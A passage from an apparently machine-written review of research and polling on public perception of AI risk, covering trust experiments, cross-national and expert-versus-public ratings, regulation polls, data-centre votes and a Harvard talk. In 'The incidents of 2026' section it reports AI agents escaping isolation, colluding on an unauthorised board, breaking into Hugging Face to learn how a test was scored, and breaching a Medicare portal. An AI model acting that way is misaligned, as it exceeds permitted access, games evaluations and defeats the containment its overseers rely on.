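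An experiment with AI in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) comes closer to such a test. In it, 1,256 people used a program that supports financial decisions, in versions designed to seem human in different ways. Human-like designs led people to trust the program more, both intellectually and emotionally, even though a human manner is little evidence that financial advice is sound. People who trusted the program more also saw less risk. The researchers varied the design but not the trust, so the link between trust and perceived risk is only a correlation.

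If people do judge AI this way, someone who enjoys using a chatbot may see too little risk in all kinds of AI, including those unrelated to chatbots. The heuristic would produce too much fear only among people who already dislike AI.

### Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues gave the same 71 statements to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The Chinese participants saw less risk and more benefit, and their overall view was positive.

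| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 22 | 12 |
| Risk | 18 | 4 |
| Benefit | 7 | 22 |
| Value | −12 | 20 |
| Weight of risk in value | −0.34 | −0.46 |
| Weight of benefit in value | 0.72 | 0.48 |

All the differences in average ratings are statistically significant except the one for likelihood. More surprisingly, the Chinese participants were more positive about AI even though they gave risk more weight than the Germans did, and about as much weight as benefit. This is partly because their starting point was higher. According to the regression, a statement that was neither risky nor useful would get a value of about 10 in China and −10 in Germany. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government might explain this, but they did not measure it.

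The researchers recruited these participants from among their friends, relatives and acquaintances, who then invited others. They were mostly in their twenties and well educated. Only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement, so the rating for a single statement can be far off. For instance, the small German group gave AI that increases social justice a risk rating of 83, compared with 28 in the survey of 1,100 Germans. The overall difference between the countries is more believable because it fits the contrast between East Asia and Europe in the much larger World Risk Poll.

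### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

If people can worry only so much, as Weber proposes, talk of extinction could distract them from AI's present harms, as some critics say. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain.

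Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

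Present harms worried people more than extinction did. In the third and largest experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, such as bias, false information and job losses, than of causing extinction, and they thought the present harms were more likely. The ten-year limit may have contributed to this difference, since someone could fear extinction but expect it to happen after ten years.

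They also rated the impact of existential and present harms as roughly equal. Taken literally, this would mean that the end of humanity is about as bad as biased software. The ten-point scale may partly explain the result, since people who give job losses a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher. But the result also resembles the odd German ratings for the destruction of humanity, and it is what we would expect from mass numbing.

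Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment it increased the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, three or four would still pass the usual test of significance by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and not significant.

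This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals forget about bias or false information, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Rating scales also let people worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, whereas governments have to divide their budgets among risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as people, accepts the finding about individuals but notes that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

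An experiment in China could show whether the visibility of a harm, one of the qualities behind unknown risk, affects people's fear of AI and trust in it. In April 2026, Zhang (*Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026) showed 635 adults an invented social media post about either a visible or an invisible risk from AI, attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, the government and an AI. Zhang has released the data, but there seems to be no published analysis yet.

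### Fearful public, calm experts?

In the 1970s, lay people feared nuclear power far more than a small group of experts did, and many writers have assumed the same gap for every new technology. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It compares how 119 academics who work on AI and the 1,100 Germans rated the 71 statements. On average the academics saw less risk (19, compared with 35) and more benefit (15, compared with −5), but their average value rating was still negative (−4).

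The gap in perceived risk depended heavily on the statement.

| Statement | Risk, public | Risk, academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes off, flies and lands planes | 37 | −13 |
| AI drives cars independently | 36 | −11 |
| AI is more intelligent than humans | 49 | 16 |
| AI decides on medical treatments | 46 | 13 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 57 | 44 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 78 |
| AI supervises our behaviour in public | 46 | 62 |
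| AI writes the news independently | 50 | 70 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | 38 | 62 |

The academics saw more risk than the public in 17 of the 71 statements. Many of these are about surveillance, bias, crime or control over information, where the danger comes mainly from what people do with AI or build into it. The public was more worried than the academics about machines that take over from a pilot, a driver or a doctor. One exception to this pattern is AI that can recreate itself, which the academics saw as riskier.

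Only about 25 academics rated each statement, so a gap of less than about 25 points on any one statement could easily be due to chance. Every gap in the table where the academics were more worried is smaller than that, so those results are convincing mainly because so many of them concern the same few subjects. The gaps for planes and cars are about 50 points, which is much harder to dismiss as chance.

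The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. The academics had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78 per cent were men. Older Germans saw somewhat more risk in AI, but Brauner and colleagues didn't adjust their comparison for age. Men and women barely differed in how much risk they saw. The academics answered in English and the public in German. Rowe and Wright criticised earlier comparisons of experts with lay people for similar differences between the groups.

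Brauner and colleagues also report that academics give risk less weight than the public does. When they compared people, risk had a weight of −0.20 in academics' judgments of value and −0.36 in the public's, so academics who saw a lot of risk in AI weren't much more negative about it than other academics. When they compared statements, the weights were almost the same, at −0.48 for academics and −0.50 for the public. Academics as a group marked down risky statements about as much as the public did, so the first result doesn't show that experts ignore danger when they judge a particular use.

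The academics thought it very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years (−76), while the public was much less sure (−20). The public also leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI, while the academics leaned against it. Wiener predicts the opposite pattern for rare catastrophes, with experts more worried than the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts did give a higher probability than the public to a much smaller AI disaster. The results may differ because of the size of the disaster, the time frame or the choice of experts.

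The choice of experts clearly matters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give the full ranking from the MIT survey, whose experts were anything but calm about the chance of catastrophe by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers, in this case over three rounds. Assuming that nobody takes new precautions, the panel expected the most severe harm from these five of the 24 risks:

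- dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and the ability of a system to spread itself
- competition between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- false information

The first two tied at 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The list overlaps with the public's concerns. Criminal misuse had the highest risk rating in Germany, and false information was among the main concerns of the Americans and Britons in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But none of the 71 German statements mentions competition between developers, so respondents to that survey couldn't register concern about it.

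Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably make people less worried about it. Germans who felt better prepared to use AI saw slightly less risk in it, but Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Yu and colleagues found that computing students were more concerned about specific harms than students of other subjects, especially about autonomous weapons, but were also more willing to use AI products. The computing students may have felt able to manage the risks, or they may have underestimated the risks when they were part of a useful product.

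The old contrast between public and experts therefore holds for self-driving cars, automated flight and medical treatment, but poorly describes views on surveillance, bias or false information. Experts even support one of the concerns behind dread risk, that danger and responsibility fall on different people. Saeri and colleagues' panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to harm from AI, and put most of the responsibility for preventing it on developers, governments and regulators.

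## Whether perceived risk turns into action

People who fear AI can stop using it, ask for laws, vote on it or protest. These all take more effort than giving a rating, and researchers have studied them much less. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found that the vast majority of survey questions about AI are about what people think, not how they feel or what they do. Questions about very capable systems are rarer still. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found almost nothing on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks). Most of the evidence on action therefore comes from opinion polls and political events that nobody designed to test either prediction.

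### Using AI despite worrying about it

More than a billion people use AI. Half of Britons use it every week, although many worry about privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of adults had used or interacted with AI at least a few times in the past month. Yet 39 per cent expected AI to have a bad effect on the country over the next ten years, and only 18 per cent expected a good one.

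Starr, who inferred acceptable risk from the risks people already tolerate, might have counted people's use of AI as voluntary acceptance of its risks. That inference is reasonable for dangers that end when a person stops using AI, such as following a chatbot's bad advice. It is not reasonable for a superintelligence, which would endanger the heaviest users and people who had never opened a chatbot equally.

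Quitting AI would also do very little to protect the person who quits. Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that the danger would disappear if all of its billion users quit. If every user contributes equally to the danger, her quitting lowers the chance by 1 in 20 billion. Even if she values her own life at $10 million, that reduction is worth a twentieth of a cent to her, far less than a chatbot that saves her ten minutes. (If she valued all eight billion lives at the same price, quitting would be worth $4 million, but hardly anyone makes decisions that way.) Her use of AI is therefore almost no evidence of how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

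Some use of AI isn't voluntary. An employer may require it, and the Annenberg question about "interacting" with AI could cover a customer service program the caller would have preferred to avoid.

People who use AI more are less pessimistic about it. In the Annenberg survey, 54 per cent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of those who used it many times or almost every day. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education, income and other traits. How much people had heard about AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for use.

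Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it got worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity reduced fear. Either use does reassure people but something else was worrying them faster, or AI users are less fearful only because optimists use AI more.

Widespread use of AI counts against one form of overreaction. Some travellers avoided planes after the attacks of September 2001, but there has been no comparable avoidance of AI. Neglect theory correctly predicts that people will carry on as usual, but the woman in the example would also carry on, without neglecting anything.

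### Support for regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, however pollsters ask. The table below includes two polls not yet mentioned. For the first, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026; *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results. The second is a survey of voters for a Harvard centre, covered in *Poll* (MediaPost, 2026). The table also includes *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) and a second Quinnipiac poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September.

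| Source | What the question was about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% in favour |
| Labow | whether the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control | about 80% extremely or very important |
| MediaPost | regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favour |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | how much the government has done to regulate AI | 68% too little, 8% too much |
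| Navigator Research | more or less regulation | 66% more, 12% less |

Support is highest for safety standards and human control, which are hard to oppose, and lowest for plain "more regulation". None of these summaries includes a trade-off. Someone who favours safety standards might change their mind if the standards delayed a new medicine or raised the price of a chatbot.

The paradigm predicts that people who dread a technology will want strict rules for it, and these results support that. But dread can't be the only reason, because Navigator Research found that 62 per cent of frequent AI users and 57 per cent of people who said they love the technology also wanted more regulation.

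People's demands are also fairly moderate. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. About half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought promoting innovation should be an important government goal. It is hard to call these demands an overreaction, since the downsides of slowing down could be small or very large depending on how governments did it.

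Much of the demand for action on AI has little to do with catastrophe. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The Annenberg respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. A privacy law might satisfy many of them without making a superintelligence any safer.

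### How AI ranks as a political issue

Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025 only 7 per cent included AI. By October 2026 the figure had tripled to 21 per cent, about the same as for crime and taxes. Inflation and the cost of living got 61 per cent, jobs and the economy 44 per cent, and healthcare 41 per cent.

Since 66 per cent wanted more regulation, at least two-thirds of that group must have left AI out of their top five. People were choosing from a list, and fewer would probably have named AI without one.

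Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top concerns before the November elections. In April, only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Politicians who hear this from their staff have little reason to act on AI, even if most voters would support them.

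People say AI may threaten human survival but rank it well below prices, which is the best evidence here for neglect theory. But ranking inflation first may be reasonable if you can't pay the rent. Voters may also doubt that voting will help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent agreed with neither party's policies on AI. A voter who is very worried about AI but sees no difference between the candidates will sensibly vote on something else.

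The tripling since December is harder for neglect theory to explain, because there had been some smaller incidents but no catastrophe to change people's minds.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

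Another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not find out until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Both incidents should have had high signal potential. As at Three Mile Island, the direct harm was small compared with what people could infer about the future. They could conclude from the first that developers can't reliably contain their own systems, and from the second that the public may not hear about a failure for months.

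The table compares polls from before and after the break-in. The figures on human extinction come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, and the May figure for the pace of AI comes from YouGov (2026).

| Measure | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI among top five issues | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |
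| Want more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, September) |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September) |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September) |

AI rose as a priority, which fits the idea of signal potential, but most of the rise came after August. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast did not jump. It was lower in September than in May, but different pollsters asked the question, so this isn't good evidence of a fall.

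Some of the concern predated the incidents. In a survey in late June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. In the Annenberg surveys, expectations about AI and support for regulation barely changed between early spring and June and July, which suggests that opinion was stable in the months just before the break-in.

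Warnings from the AI industry in September are a competing explanation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked its poll to warnings from industry figures. Britons were growing more worried too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which appeared after a week of such warnings. The campaign can't explain the British respondents' worry, since they were not voting in the American elections, but the warnings or the incidents could.

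The effects of the incidents and the executives' warnings are hard to separate. The incidents may have led executives to speak out, in which case the warnings helped spread the signal, as social amplification theory would predict. News coverage could help distinguish the two causes, but polls about AI by CBS News, the Associated Press and the Economist between mid-September and early October show only that editors were interested in AI. A proper comparison would count stories about the incidents and stories about the warnings separately, before and after July. Researchers could also describe the break-in to a random half of a sample and see whether it changed their answers.

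Politics seems to matter as well. Since 2023, concern about extinction has risen by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives. One might expect a frightening event to alarm both groups. Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and liberals may be reacting partly to him. But the comparison covers three years, so much of the rise could have happened before the incidents.

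Official responses were more directly connected to the incidents. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Information Age describes Australia's plans for new controls as a response to the Medicare breach. Neither government waited for deaths before responding, which counts against the idea that institutions ignore unprecedented dangers until a disaster happens.

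Suing a company whose product broke into another company's systems is fairly ordinary and doesn't require dread of superintelligence. The responses so far look much milder than those to Three Mile Island. More worry isn't necessarily an overreaction, because the break-in was evidence that isolating AI agents can fail.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centre construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

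Voters' rejection of data centres is political action and resembles the backlash that the paradigm predicts, though fear of AI was not necessarily their reason. Ballot measures were probably held where opponents were best organised, so the opponents' victories in nearly every vote exaggerate how united the country is.

In March, 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant, the classic dreaded hazard. When Gallup asked opponents of data centres why in April, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 per cent who mentioned water and 18 per cent energy. Another 16 per cent mentioned pollution. About a fifth were concerned about the quality of local life, and a similar share about costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons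 were concerns about AI itself.

These concerns have some basis. Fortune (2026) reports that data centres use about 4.4 per cent of American electricity, up from 1.9 per cent in 2018, and could use 12 per cent by 2028. By 2030 AI's demand for water could equal the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans. That is only 2 or 3 per cent of the population, but water supplies are local, so demand that is small nationally can still strain a town's supply.

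Worry about the environment seems to explain opposition to local data centres better than worry about energy does. Among people who worried about the quality of the environment, 78 per cent opposed a local data centre, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not. For worry about the price and availability of energy, the figures were 73 and 65 per cent.

The Annenberg surveys test more directly whether fear of AI was responsible for opposition to data centres. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early spring and summer, while views of AI stayed the same. Heavy users of AI were much more positive about it than non-users, but almost as likely to oppose a data centre near them (60 and 64 per cent). If dread of AI were the main reason, opposition should have varied with people's views of AI.

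Mentioning AI in the question doesn't seem to affect opposition to data centres much. Gallup asked about data centres "for artificial intelligence" and found 71 per cent opposed. Annenberg asked about "new data centers" at around the same time and found 49 per cent opposed, but its respondents could also say that they neither supported nor opposed them. Among those who took a side, 70 per cent were opposed.

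AI probably still has some influence. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, nearly 80 per cent of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five listed factors, including AI development, the environment and local resources. People can easily agree that they considered something when a questionnaire names it, so this result may overstate AI's influence, while Gallup's open question may understate it.

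Distrust of technology companies is another possible reason people oppose data centres. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that this distrust runs across party lines, as does opposition to data centres. People who distrust a developer may not believe its figures on water or noise, so reassuring descriptions may do little to reduce opposition. In a survey experiment at Caltech, more than 60 per cent of respondents opposed a local data centre, and the result differed little whether the description compared its electricity use with that of 100,000 homes or an aluminium smelter.

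The paradigm might still explain the votes if the hazard is the data centre rather than AI. Companies impose data centres on neighbourhoods, where residents put up with the noise while people elsewhere get most of the benefits, so data centres may score high on dread risk. This is a guess, and testing it would require ratings of data centres on the nine scales. As evidence about AI catastrophe, though, the votes support neither prediction. Opponents can also win every vote without reducing that risk if companies build the same computers in another town.

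### An evening at Harvard

Neglect theory suggests that people would worry more about AI catastrophe if they could picture how it would happen. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to explain to an audience at Harvard how such a catastrophe would happen. The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions afterward.

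Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

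That overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent and 60 to 80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate the results. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so a few people moving up one range can raise it by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 did not change.

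People who knew less about the subject changed more:

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who had heard least about the danger became more worried after a talk explained it, which supports neglect theory. However, their estimates before the talk were much like everyone else's, and they should have been lower if unfamiliarity had made them neglect the risk. The apparent fall among experts could easily be chance, because only two of the ten changed their answers.

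The bigger problem is that people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unusual. Of those who came, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls with the same wording. People willing to listen may also be easier to persuade than the general public. The results could overestimate the effect on people who would never attend, or underestimate it if those people have more room to change their minds.

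Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The survey was anonymous, but some people may have given higher answers because they felt that the speaker, who was one of the two researchers, expected them. In Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments, reading about catastrophe had only a modest effect.

After the talk, 85 per cent strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority, up from 73 per cent. But people can agree with this without acting on it, and Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone planned to donate, write to a politician or use AI less.
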